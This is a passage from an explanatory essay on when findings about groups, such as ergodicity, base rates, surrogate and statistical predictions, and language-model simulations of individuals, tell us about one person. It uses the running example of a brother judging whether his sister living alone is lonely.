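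As with typing errors, the pattern in people's feelings across a group can be the reverse of the pattern within each person. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, imagine a researcher who finds that everybody he follows becomes less anxious after a drink. But when he surveys a large group on a single evening, the people who have drunk more are more anxious. Similarly, people who live with others might be less lonely on average than people who live alone, while a particular woman would be lonelier with a flatmate she didn't get on with. The brother therefore can't tell how a flatmate would affect his sister by comparing people who have flatmates with people who don't.

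Percentages have the same problem. Hamaker and Hoekstra give the hypothetical case of a survey in which 1 percent of teenagers have had a panic attack in the past two weeks. It doesn't follow that each teenager has a 1 percent chance of one in any two weeks, because a few may have them often and most never. Likewise, if 40 percent of people living alone feel lonely on a given evening, they could be the same people every evening, in which case most people who live alone are never lonely. Or everyone could be lonely on two evenings in five, and many could still truthfully say that they are content on the whole. A survey of a single evening can't show which is true.

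Researchers can easily slip from a claim about a group to a claim about one member without noticing. Hamaker and Hoekstra describe how the psychologist Jaan Valsiner noticed researchers switching from the plural to the singular as they explained their results. In one paper, adolescents who argued a lot with their mothers tended to spend more time with their fathers. The researchers then suggested that adolescents found the relationship with "the mother" stressful and turned to "the father" for support. They were using a process within a single family to explain data about differences among families.

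### Ergodicity

Data about a group can describe each of its members if the process being studied is *ergodic*, meaning that a snapshot of many people has the same statistical properties as a long record of any one of them. The idea comes from thermodynamics, and Peter Molenaar brought it into psychology to argue that researchers should study individuals over time.

According to Hamaker and Schuurman, an ergodic process must be stationary, meaning that its average, spread and correlations do not change over time, and homogeneous, meaning that they are the same for everybody. Loneliness is not homogeneous if some people are generally lonelier than others, and not stationary if a widow's loneliness eases over the years. Either is enough to stop it being ergodic, and almost nothing else that psychologists study is ergodic either. Even if loneliness were ergodic, the brother would learn from the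 group only how often his sister was lonely, not whether she was lonely tonight.

Researchers often draw conclusions about individuals from group averages without checking that this is justified. In *Most psychological researchers assume their samples are ergodic*, Speelman, Parker and colleagues (2024) examined a year of articles in three leading journals of clinical, educational and cognitive psychology, and found such conclusions in the vast majority. The problem was most common in cognitive psychology, where researchers often make claims about mechanisms that everybody shares. The count doesn't show how many of the conclusions were wrong, because an unchecked assumption may still be harmless. To find that out, researchers need many ratings from each of many people.

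### Comparing people with themselves

Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, made this comparison with six datasets from the United States and the Netherlands. Five contained repeated ratings of mood or symptoms, and one contained heart recordings. In the first dataset, 78 adults, 43 with depression or generalised anxiety disorder and 35 healthy, rated their symptoms on their phones four times a day for about a month. They gave an average of 130 sets of ratings each.

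One can picture the data as a grid with a column for each person and a row for each occasion. A correlation calculated along a row shows whether the people who are most depressed at that time also take the least pleasure in things. A correlation calculated down a column shows whether one person takes less pleasure in things when she is more depressed. Fisher and colleagues calculated both for three pairs of symptoms:

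| Symptoms | Average correlation across people | Average correlation within a person | Standard deviation of the within-person correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | .75 | .47 | .23 |
| Depressed mood and worry | .71 | .40 | .22 |
| Fear and avoiding activities | .46 | .23 | .23 |

The symptoms were correlated much more strongly across people than within them. For depressed mood and worry, the correlation for individuals ranged from −.11 to .89, so a few people did not worry more when they were depressed. But over all six sets of data, Fisher and colleagues found that the averages across people and within them agreed in four of nine comparisons, all four of which involved correlations between pleasant and unpleasant emotions.

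The mixture of patients and healthy people probably explains part of the difference in the first set. *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation* (Hamaker, 2024) shows that a correlation measured at one time is a weighted sum of the between-person and within-person correlations. For example, suppose stable differences between people account for 60 percent of the variance in both symptoms. If people's typical levels correlate at .94 and their ups and downs at .47, the correlation on any one occasion will be about .75 (0.6 × 0.94 + 0.4 × 0.47). Patients are high on both symptoms and healthy people are low on both, so combining them makes the stable differences large. In a more ordinary group, the correlation across people might well have been closer to .47.

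### Do people really differ this much?

Fisher and colleagues mainly emphasized that within-person correlations varied two to four times as much as correlations across people. For depressed mood and loss of pleasure, the standard deviation was .23 within people and .07 across people. They concluded that findings about groups are much less accurate for individuals than they appear.

Hamaker and Ryan (2019), in *A squared standard error is not a measure of individual differences*, objected that the smaller figure is a standard error. It measures how much a correlation for the whole group varies by chance, so it shrinks as the group grows. For a correlation of .75, it is about .05 with 78 people and about .005 with 7,800. If Fisher and colleagues had recruited a hundred times as many people, the within-person correlations would have appeared to vary more than 40 times as much as the group ones,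 even with no change in anyone's symptoms.

*Reply to Hamaker and Ryan* (Fisher, Jeronimus and Medaglia, 2019) is subtitled "Within-sample temporal instability in cross-sectional estimates". That fairly describes the .07, which comes from the same 78 people on different occasions. But the .07 doesn't measure how much people differ from one another, so Hamaker and Ryan seem to be right that the ratio means little.

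The .23 can be checked in a better way, by comparing it with the amount of variation that chance would produce in each person's own ratings. The standard error of a correlation is roughly:

standard error = (1 − r²) ÷ √(n − 1)

A correlation of .47 calculated from one person's 130 ratings has a standard error of about .07. So if all 78 people had the same true correlation, their estimates would have a standard deviation of about .07. The observed standard deviation is .23, and removing the part due to chance leaves about .22 (√(0.23² − 0.07²)).

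This calculation treats the 130 ratings as independent, but they aren't, because someone who feels low at noon will probably still feel low at four. When Fisher and colleagues removed this carry-over statistically, however, the standard deviation only fell from .23 to .22. Chance alone could explain a spread that large only if the 130 ratings contained no more information than about 12 independent ones. So people seem to differ in how closely their depressed mood and loss of pleasure go together. Some of that difference may simply reflect how rarely some people felt depressed, since a healthy person who was hardly ever depressed that month could not show a strong link.

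If the true correlations are normally distributed around .47 with a standard deviation of .22, about 98 percent of people have a positive correlation, but only about 10 percent have one of .75 or higher. The group result therefore has the right direction for nearly everybody but is too strong for about nine people in ten. The brother could reasonably expect from a finding like this that his sister will enjoy things less when she is low, but he would not know how much less.

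### What carries over without ergodicity

Fisher and colleagues wrote that findings about a group apply to individuals "only" if the process is ergodic. Adolf and Fried, in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, reply that this is too strict. A process can be more or less ergodic, and a group result may still apply to individuals once researchers account for differences between people. They call this *conditional equivalence*. For example, among typists with the same training and skill, the faster ones would probably make more mistakes, just as each typist makes more mistakes when typing faster.

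If researchers choose at random who receives a treatment and who doesn't, the two groups will be alike on average, so the difference between them afterwards shows how much the treatment changed people on average. This is why doctors can use drug trials to decide what to prescribe. But some people may change in the opposite direction from the average. Suppose a trial gave flatmates to 100 people who lived alone, and 60 became less lonely by 3 points while 40 became lonelier by 2. The average would show an improvement of 1 point, and the brother could cite it to his sister even though a flatmate might make her lonelier.

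How much a finding about a group says about one member depends on the topic. *What ergodicity means for you* (2024) uses simulated data to show that changes within people can be entirely independent of the differences between them. When they are, comparing people reveals nothing about how any one of them changes.

### How many people show the effect?

At a livestock show in 1906, visitors guessed the weight of an ox. Francis Galton worked out that their average guess was 1,197 pounds, the ox's exact weight. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023), in *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions*, point out that only one visitor had guessed 1,197, and that others were off by hundreds of pounds. "People judged the ox's weight perfectly" would therefore be a misleading summary.

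Readers tend to assume that a claim about a group describes most of its members. McManus and colleagues showed 588 members of the public and 244 researchers a typical claim from a psychology paper, of the form "people judged X as better than Y", and asked what percentage of participants the claim was meant to describe. For a simple comparison, 81 percent of the public and 73 percent of the researchers gave a figure above 50 percent.

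McManus and colleagues then reanalysed data from ten published papers, counting the participants whose own answers matched the pattern in the averages. The proportion ranged from 3 to 50 percent. In one of their own studies, people on average thought better of someone who helped a stranger than of someone who helped a relative, but this reversed when the helper had to choose between the two. Only about 30 percent of participants showed both effects.

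These figures do not show how common the problem is, because McManus and colleagues went looking for examples. They also counted only people who matched every part of a pattern. In the study about strangers and relatives, 51 percent of participants showed the first effect and 55 percent showed the second. If the two effects were unrelated, about 28 percent of participants would show both (0.51 × 0.55), and the actual share was close to that. The 3 percent came from a paper whose claim did not fully match even its own averages.

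Random error is another explanation. If someone gives each story a single rating on a sliding scale, a slip of the finger can reverse a small preference. McManus and colleagues tried to reduce such errors in four experiments, for instance by letting people practise with the scale or see all the stories before rating any of them. Even then, only 17 to 27 percent of people showed the full pattern. But each person made very few ratings, and McManus and colleagues accept that the true proportions could be much higher or lower.

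The brother's newspaper also claimed that people who live alone say they are content but are lonely. Suppose 70 percent of them say they are content and 60 percent are lonely. Each part of the claim is then true of most of them, but both parts might be true of as few as 30 percent.

The pattern in the averages can still be the best guess about a new person, even when it is wrong for most people. In the study about strangers and relatives, about 30 percent of participants matched that pattern, while the next most common pattern described only about 13 percent.

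### Measuring one person

The brother could avoid arguing from a group by measuring his sister, but he would need more than one measurement. Psychological tests usually contain too much random error to say much about one person, even when they work well for comparing groups. The error in one person's score is:

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

Suppose scores on a loneliness questionnaire have a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of .8, which most researchers would consider good. The standard error of measurement is then about 4.5 points, so if the woman scored 40, her true score could easily be anywhere from 31 to 49. In an average over 400 people, these errors would almost cancel out.

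The implicit association test is worse at measuring one person. *The individual-level precision of implicit measures* reports a calculation by Ulrich Schimmack, a critic of the test, who used the test's validity instead of its reliability. For a person who scores 0.30 on a scale from −2 to 2, the plausible range runs from −0.51 to 1.11, so the test doesn't show which group she associates with unpleasant things.

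Mood ratings become more informative as they accumulate. Shryock, Condon and Weston, in *The stability of intraindividual means and standard deviations of affect*, used data from two studies in which people rated their emotions repeatedly during separate periods. With an average of 14 ratings per person, people's average mood in one period correlated at .50 with their average a year later. It took 42 ratings for the variability of their mood to be as stable, and for many emotions even the largest number of ratings available was not enough.

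By the earlier formula, a correlation of .50 reduces the error in a prediction by about 13 percent, compared with 5 percent for a correlation of .30. So her brother could probably predict the woman's mood next year better from two weeks of her daily ratings than from a typical finding about people who live alone. A correlation of .50 is still modest, partly because people's lives change over a year. He should not draw conclusions about her usual mood from one gloomy phone call.

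### Which group does she belong to?

To judge his sister from a finding about a group, the brother has to choose the group. The *base rate* is the share of a group that has some feature, such as being lonely, and the *reference class* is the group whose base rate he uses. His sister belongs to many groups with different base rates, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing one of these groups the *reference class problem*. John Venn described it in 1866, pointing out that every individual has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes.

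The surveys of people living alone show how much the choice of group can matter. About 20 percent were lonely in the population-based study of older adults, about 50 percent in the Chinese survey of people aged 65 and over, and 74 percent among 75-year-old Swedish women. Some of this variation arises because the surveys used different questions in different places. But if the woman were 75 and Swedish, "an older person who lives alone" and "a 75-year-old Swedish woman who lives alone" would both describe her correctly, and the second would give her brother more reason to worry.

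Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This is sensible, but narrow classes tend to be small, which makes their rates less certain. If 300 in a sample of 1,000 older women living alone are lonely, the true rate is probably between 27 and 33 percent. If the brother narrows the class to women who also have a garden, a close friend nearby and a history of turning down flatmates, he may find only ten. If three of those are lonely, the true rate could be anything from about 7 to 65 percent. The narrowest class contains only his sister, and he can't know the rate in that class without already knowing whether she is lonely.

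A person can also belong to two narrow groups whose rates conflict. Suppose loneliness is common among divorced women who live alone and rare among people who live alone by choice. The woman may belong to both groups, and there may be no survey of people who do. The brother can't just average the two rates, since choosing to live alone might make divorced women much less lonely or have no effect on them.

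He can test his choice of class by checking whether narrowing it further would change the rate. If loneliness is as common among people with gardens as among those without, he can ignore gardens. But if the rate is half as high among people who chose to live alone, he needs to take that choice into account. This is close to Adolf and Fried's point about allowing for the ways in which people differ. The test also guards against picking whichever class gives the answer he wanted, because he has to explain why he left out features that would have changed the rate.

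He can't leave out that his sister says she is content, so even the Swedish figure is a weak reason to overrule her. How to combine a base rate with a person's own word is a separate question.

### When a finding about a group is strong evidence

Some base rates are so high that, for practical purposes, we can apply them to a person without studying that person first. A man who puts his hand on a hot stove, for example, is almost certainly in pain. Such rates are most likely where a process works in much the same way in everybody. McManus and colleagues expect group results to describe individuals better in research on perception, where people share the same basic physiology, than in research on social judgement, where values and knowledge vary more.

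The class also has to be narrow enough to take account of the features that matter, and large enough for the rate to be reliable. If 19 of 20 people like the woman were lonely, the rate in the sample would be 95 percent, but the true rate could be as low as 75 percent. If 950 of 1,000 were lonely, and no further detail about her seemed likely to change the rate, her brother would need good evidence to think she was an exception.

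Findings about groups matter most when there is little other evidence. A doctor treating an unconscious stranger may have nothing else to go on, and researchers have tested how well relatives and statistical models predict what such patients would want. The brother, by contrast, has known his sister for decades and can visit her and ask her. Each thing he learns about her places her in a narrower group, and the newspaper's figure becomes less relevant unless the study covered people in that group.

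How high the rate must be also depends on what he plans to do. If there is an even chance that she is lonely, he loses little by inviting her to supper. He would need much better evidence before urging her to give up her flat.

If he does rely on base rates, he should use them for his sister's preference as well as her feeling. In the Chinese survey, most of the lonely people who lived alone said they preferred living alone. Judging only by that group, he should guess that she would rather stay where she is, even if she is lonely.

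## Can relatives or statistical models predict a person's preferences?

If a patient is in a coma and has left no written instructions, most American states direct doctors to a *surrogate*, usually a close relative or someone she named in advance, who is supposed to choose what she would have chosen. This practice is probably the brother's best example of people sensibly relying on something other than a person's own word, and researchers have measured how well it works.

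### How often relatives are right

In a typical study, a patient imagines a scenario, such as lying in a coma for months after a stroke with little chance of waking, and says whether she would want doctors to revive her if her heart stopped. Her surrogate separately guesses her answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz and colleagues, 2006) combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios. Surrogates guessed correctly 68 percent of the time. Those whom patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and talking about treatment beforehand made no difference.

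Other research gives similar figures. The median accuracy was 71 percent in the studies reviewed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*. Two of those studies found that surrogates did better if they had discussed the patient's wishes or heard her talk about her values, so conversation may sometimes help. But *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, describes earlier work in which discussion only made surrogates less likely to say they didn't know. If that is typical, talking can make relatives more confident without making them more accurate.

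A surrogate may score high without knowing the patient well. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* tested 200 patient-surrogate pairs. The table compares the surrogates with someone who always guesses what most patients chose.

| Patient's choice | Surrogates correct | Always guessing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| A clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
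| A procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Joining a standard clinical trial or taking the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

In the first scenario, 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, and surrogates identified only one of the five who didn't. Researchers allow for this kind of easy success with a statistic called *kappa*:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

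Patients and surrogates each said yes 97.5 percent of the time, so they would have agreed about 95.1 percent of the time if the surrogates had guessed at random in those proportions. They actually agreed 96 percent of the time, which gives a kappa of only 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappas in the study ranged from −0.02 to 0.18.

Surrogates may go wrong partly because they consult their own wishes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people thought they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely set their own aside. Some errors may also have come from differences in how much risk the partners would accept. The brother should watch for his own wishes influencing his judgment, because if he would hate to live alone, he will find it hard to imagine that his sister doesn't hate it.

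### Predicting from what most people want

If relatives often predict a patient's wishes no better than someone guessing the most common answer, doctors might do as well by using that answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a rule that uses only the patient's prognosis. It predicts that she wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1 percent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and that otherwise she doesn't. The rule was right in 78.5 percent of cases, and surrogates in the same scenarios were right in 78.4 percent.

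Both scores are well above the 68 percent in the earlier review, probably because the scenarios that Shalowitz and colleagues could use were easier. The rule is also wrong about everyone in the minority, even when their families know what they want. In one American survey, 75 percent of adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, so the rule would be wrong about every patient who did want this.

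In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, the *patient preference predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their characteristics, values and treatment preferences. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient would want. Its designers would have to decide which characteristics to use, which is the reference class problem again.

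Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first patient preference predictor to use machine learning, with data from 1,811 Swiss adults. Their three models predicted whether people would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The best was right 70.6 percent of the time, and all three did better than the participants' partners. How good these results are depends on how many people wanted resuscitation. If 65 percent did, for example, predicting yes for everybody would be right 65 percent of the time.

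### The patient's word as the standard

All these studies count a prediction as correct when it matches what the patient said. They can therefore show that a model predicts a woman's answer better than her husband does, but they can't show that either knows her preference better than she does. A loneliness detector fitted to people's own reports has the same limitation. The studies also give the brother no reason to overrule his sister, because she has already told him her answer and he doesn't need to guess it.

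A patient's answer to a hypothetical question may still differ from what she would want when the time came. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, point out that nobody can check this with her while she is unconscious. Even if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. They suggest also studying people who are close to losing the ability to decide. Researchers would again have to ask these people what they want, shortly before they lose it and, where possible, after they recover, and compare their answers with the predictions.

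### Personalised predictors and autonomy

Some philosophers object to predicting a patient's wishes from population data even when the prediction is accurate. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* states the objection that a medical decision should reflect the patient's own values, and her age, race or income are not values. For example, a woman might want to refuse a transfusion for religious reasons, and a model might correctly predict her refusal only because most people in her area refuse. Doctors who followed the model would do what she wanted, but without considering her religious beliefs.

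In 2024 Earp and colleagues proposed a *personalised patient preference predictor*, or P4, to meet this objection. They would adapt a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to text written by or about the patient, so that it would predict her choice from information specific to her. As of April 2026 they were still working on a prototype and had not formally tested it.

Critics replied that a P4 would not understand the patient's reasons and so could not respect them. Earp and colleagues answer that this depends on what "understand" means. A model might follow a line of reasoning without any experience of understanding it. Their answer seems fair, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the patient's autonomy may depend on who decides as well as on which reasons count. A relative who correctly guesses what the patient wants hasn't let the patient decide either, though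 the patient may have wanted that relative to choose.

Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggested that the model could draft a set of instructions while the patient is still well, and she could correct them. The model's errors would then matter much less.

### Simulating one person's answers

Researchers have tested language models much more on surveys than on medical choices. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also took surveys and played games with real money. A language model then read each person's interview and answered further questions as that person.

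The first version of the study became known for reporting 85 percent accuracy. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, the researchers got this figure by dividing the model's accuracy by the participants' own consistency, because people don't always repeat their own answers two weeks later. The model therefore got fewer than 85 percent of the answers right.

In a later version, Park and colleagues used the newer model Claude Opus 5.5 and combined each person's interview with their survey answers. The model matched people's answers 72.8 percent of the time, and people matched their own earlier answers 79.5 percent of the time. The first figure is 92 percent of the second, but always picking the most common answer would have been right 59.3 percent of the time, or 75 percent by the same calculation. It is fairer to say that the model covered about two-thirds of the distance between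 that simple guess and people's own consistency.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports much weaker results. The researchers built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a language model that person's answers to more than 500 questions. In an earlier test, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), similar twins had matched people's answers 88 percent as often as people matched their own answers when asked again. The researchers then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job, and compared each person's answer with the twin's.

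The table shows the main results of both projects. "Closeness" runs from 0 to 1, and a prediction that is one point off on a 7-point scale scores 0.83. The correlation measures how well the predictions distinguished one person from another on the same question.

| Information used | Park and colleagues: exact answers predicted | Peng and colleagues: closeness | Peng and colleagues: correlation across people |
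|---|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 35% | 0.629 | .00 |
| Nothing about the individual | 59.3% | 0.734 | .08 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.746 | .15 |
| The person's own detailed answers | 72.8% | 0.748 | .20 |

In Peng and colleagues' studies, a model given 500 of a person's answers did not predict her next answer significantly more accurately than one given 14 demographic facts about her. The simulations also resembled the unpersonalised model more than the people they were supposed to imitate. Park and colleagues' best simulations instead resembled the person more, agreeing with her 73 percent of the time and with a generic simulation 64 percent of the time.

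The newer model may explain part of the difference, but the questions probably matter too. Park and colleagues mostly predicted answers to a standard social survey. Their interviews directly contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to roughly four in ten more. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations. The detailed information also didn't help Park and colleagues predict behavior in the games with real money. Their simulations' average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting that everyone would make the average choice. Detailed information about what someone has said may therefore help a model predict her future answers more than her choices.

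### Groups and individuals

A model can predict a group's average correctly but distinguish its members poorly, or the reverse. Peng and colleagues imagine two people who are alike in age, income and other demographics. One rates her lack of control over her life as 2 out of 7, and the other rates hers as 4. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, which gives the right average but misses the difference between them. A model given more information might predict 3 and 5. This ranks them correctly, but both predictions and the average are one point too high.

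For group averages, Peng and colleagues' twins were off by 0.35 standard deviations, which the researchers calculate is about as accurate as asking ten people. Park and colleagues' simulations were off by 0.31 standard deviations when they used demographics and 0.16 when they used interviews and surveys. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that uses no individual records. It correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 76.8 percent for a statistical model based on demographics. A government planning a housing programme might find that useful, but the score doesn't measure how well the system would predict one tenant's answer.

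Predicting individuals is still harder than predicting groups. Jia and Sharma (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built simulated members of a Dutch survey panel from their earlier answers. The simulations matched the overall spread of answers better than they predicted individuals' answers. They did best when most people gave similar answers, and worst on subjective questions and for people whose answers were unusual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar pattern for personality, where models often had a low average error simply because their predictions stayed close to what is typical.

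Such models could easily be wrong about a woman who is content living alone when others expect her to be lonely. They might also be least useful where people have something to hide. Peng and colleagues found that the models' answers correlated less with people's own answers on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable, and the models seemed more inclined than the people to give that answer.

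### What people are thinking about

Knowing what a person is weighing up may help predict her preferences more than knowing what kind of person she is. In *Computational Analysis of 100K Choice Dilemmas*, Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues (2025) used a language model to list the costs and benefits in dilemmas that people had posted on Reddit, and coded these on 207 attributes, such as money, safety and closeness to family. Two groups of 300 people then rated how strongly they would prefer each option in eight of the dilemmas. One group's dilemmas set family closeness against financial prudence, and the other's set a fulfilling marriage against money.

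The researchers predicted a person's answer to one dilemma from their answers to others with a similar structure. This accounted for 14 percent of the variation in one group's preferences and 17 percent in the other's, while age and gender accounted for less than 2 percent. The prediction still relied on what the person had said about other choices, and it left most of the variation unexplained.

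In two further studies, 604 people listed their thoughts while considering one dilemma and then chose. Afterwards, they marked each thought as a drawback or benefit of either option. The balance of these marks accounted for 42 percent of the variation in preferences in one study and 32 percent in the other. Some people may have marked their thoughts to fit the choice they had just made. When a language model did the marking instead, the figures fell to 34 and 17 percent, but its marks still predicted preferences better than eight demographic characteristics or five personality traits did.

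All these choices were hypothetical, and people may think differently when they have to live with the result. Still, the brother would probably learn more by asking his sister what she thinks about when she imagines having a flatmate than by looking up what divorced women her age tend to prefer.

### What friends see better

People close to us know some things about us better than we do. In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire proposed that people should judge themselves better than others can on traits that are hard to see from outside, such as anxiety. Others should be better at judging traits that are highly desirable or undesirable, such as intelligence, because people find it hard to be objective about those traits in themselves.

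Vazire had 165 people rate their own personalities, and had four friends and up to four strangers rate each of them. She needed a standard that didn't depend on anybody's opinion, so she also tested the participants. As she explains in *Knowing Others and Being Known*, researchers can measure anxiety by asking people to give a two-minute speech about what they like and dislike about their bodies, dominance by how often they interrupt a group discussion, and intelligence with an IQ test.

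Overall, people judged themselves about as accurately as their friends judged them. They were better than their friends at judging traits such as anxiety, and worse at judging their own intelligence and attractiveness. They didn't generally flatter themselves, and their friends often rated them higher than they rated themselves. But some people rated their own intelligence and attractiveness too high and others too low, and these ratings had almost no relationship to the test results, whereas friends tended to rate the cleverest people highest.

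These results are better evidence than the medical studies about who knows a person best, because Vazire didn't assume that the person was right. They support the sister on anxiety, where people's own ratings matched their behavior better than their friends' ratings did. However, Vazire has called her early evidence on desirable and undesirable traits preliminary.

Later research partly supports her account. Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018), in *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, gave ability tests to 448 teenagers. The 14-year-olds could judge their classmates' verbal intelligence but not their own. *Believing in one's abilities* reports that across several such studies, people mostly knew better than others how well they understood themselves and dealt with other people. Friends may have little insight into private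 mental habits. In *Assessing the accuracy of self-reported self-talk*, friends were no better than strangers at estimating how often someone said they talked to themselves, and on one measure they were worse.

Vazire advises trusting people about their mental and emotional lives, including how happy or pessimistic they tend to be, and trusting their friends about whether they are selfish or charming. Loneliness doesn't clearly belong in either group, because it is hard to see, which favours trusting the sister, but it also carries a stigma, which might make her less objective. The brother could fairly say that a friend might notice a stigmatised feeling first. But he would need visible signs, such as her giving up her weekly dinners with friends, and those could have other explanations.

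Vazire's account is harder to apply to preferences. An IQ test can show that someone has overrated her intelligence, but no similar test can show that she has misjudged whether she would rather live alone. Researchers could compare her answer and her brother's prediction with what she later chooses, but she might choose differently because her circumstances had changed. She can also decide some of her preferences, but not her intelligence. And the paid observers in the study by Morris and colleagues knew less about what mattered to a person than that person did.

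The brother could test how well he knows his sister's preferences. Before his next visit, he could write down how he thinks she would answer 20 questions, such as whether she would rather spend a free Saturday with friends or alone, and how he thinks most people would answer them. He could then ask her the questions. If his guesses about her match her answers no better than his guesses about most people do, he probably doesn't know her preferences as well as he thinks. If they match much better, he has some reason to trust his judgement on questions she hasn't answered.

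## How much weight should a person's own word carry?

The woman has told her brother that she is content living alone and would rather stay where she is, and he has to decide how much to believe her. Philosophers call what people tell one another *testimony*, and they disagree about what entitles a listener to accept it.

### Two views of testimony

*Non-reductionists*, whose view goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, think we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason not to, which they call a *defeater*. A tourist who asks a stranger the way to her hotel can believe the answer, provided nothing about the stranger seems wrong.

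*Reductionists*, who follow David Hume, think a listener needs positive evidence that the speaker is reliable, as well as a lack of reasons for doubt, and that this evidence can't itself rest on testimony. They mainly worry about gullibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. If a lack of reasons for doubt were enough, a reader could justifiably believe an anonymous blogger she knew nothing about.

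Some reductionists want evidence that people in general tell the truth. Critics reply that nobody could personally check enough facts to find this out, and that reliability depends on the subject. In the encyclopedia's example, your friends are probably very good at telling you what music they like and less good on politics. Other reductionists ask only for evidence that this speaker is reliable on this subject and occasion. That seems to imply that three-year-olds aren't justified in believing their parents, since they can't yet have checked whether their parents are reliable. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker has therefore suggested requiring such evidence only of adults.

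Reductionism looks especially demanding for reports of feelings. You can check a friend's claim to have a puppy by going to see it, but you can't check whether the woman is content that way. If the positive evidence had to come from inspecting the feeling itself, nobody could justifiably believe anyone who reported a headache.

But her brother can check indirectly. For decades he has seen her put on a jumper when she says she is cold and leave a party when she says she wants to. This is better evidence that she reports her wants reliably than that she reports faint moods reliably, because wants more often lead to something he can see.

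Non-reductionists would tell him to believe her unless he has a reason to doubt her. This presumption is broader than first-person authority, which applies only to what people say sincerely. He might cite the newspaper study, which would be such a reason if it were sound and applied to her. On either view, he then needs to know how much more likely she is to say she wants to live alone if she does than if she doesn't.

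### Counting her word once

Suppose 30 percent of a group want to live alone. Those who want to say so 90 percent of the time, and the rest say so 20 percent of the time, perhaps out of pride. Among 100 people, the numbers would be:

| | Say they want to live alone | Don't say so | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want to | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Don't want to | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 41 | 59 | 100 |

Of the 41 people who say they want to live alone, 27 do want to, so hearing a person say it raises the chance that it is true from 30 percent to 66 percent.

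The same calculation is quicker with odds:

new odds = old odds × (how often people say it if it's true ÷ how often they say it if it's false)

The old odds are 30 to 70, and she is 4.5 times as likely to make the statement if it's true as if it's false (90 ÷ 20). The new odds are therefore 135 to 70, which is again 66 percent.

Suppose instead that a study found that only 40 percent of people who *say* they want to live alone mean it. She is in that group because she said so, so the 40 percent already takes her word into account. Her brother should start from odds of 40 to 60 and change them only for further evidence. If he learns that she turned down a good offer to share with a friend, and this is four times more likely if she means what she says than if she doesn't, the odds become 160 to 60, a probability of about 73 percent.

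The factor of four has to hold among people who say they want to live alone. If she only repeated the claim more firmly, that wouldn't qualify, because someone who had said it insincerely would probably repeat it too.

The two cases are easy to confuse. The study's 40 percent already takes the woman's word into account, so someone who multiplies the odds by 4.5 because "she told me so herself" counts her word twice and gets 75 percent. Applying the 30 percent to a woman who has already spoken leaves her word out entirely. To avoid both mistakes, the brother should check whether a percentage describes everyone in the group or only those who said the thing in question.

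### What a defeater does

A defeater makes a report less informative by giving people a reason to say the same thing whether or not it's true. If social pressure led 60 percent of those who didn't want to live alone to say that they did, the chance that the woman meant it would fall from 66 to 39 percent. If 90 percent of them said so, it would fall to 30 percent, the same as before she spoke. Her words would be evidence against her wanting to live alone only if people who didn't want to live alone were more likely to say they did than people who really wanted to.

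*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) lists four conditions that must all hold before a question's sensitivity distorts someone's answer. The person has an audience in mind, thinks it could learn or guess her answer, thinks it prefers a particular answer, and expects a bad consequence if she gives a different one. The audience may be an interviewer, a spouse in the next room, the government or even herself.

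We can also use these conditions to predict the direction of the error. The brother would like to hear that his sister wants company, and he will probably argue if she says otherwise. That pressure would push her towards agreeing with him, so we have more reason to believe her when she tells him she would rather live alone. We have less reason to believe her when she says "I'm not lonely", because she might be saying it to end the conversation.

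Fear is probably the clearest reason to discount what a person says. A citizen may reasonably worry that the government will find out what she told a pollster, even if the pollster promised anonymity. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) cites a calculation that postcode, sex and date of birth are enough to identify 87 percent of Americans.

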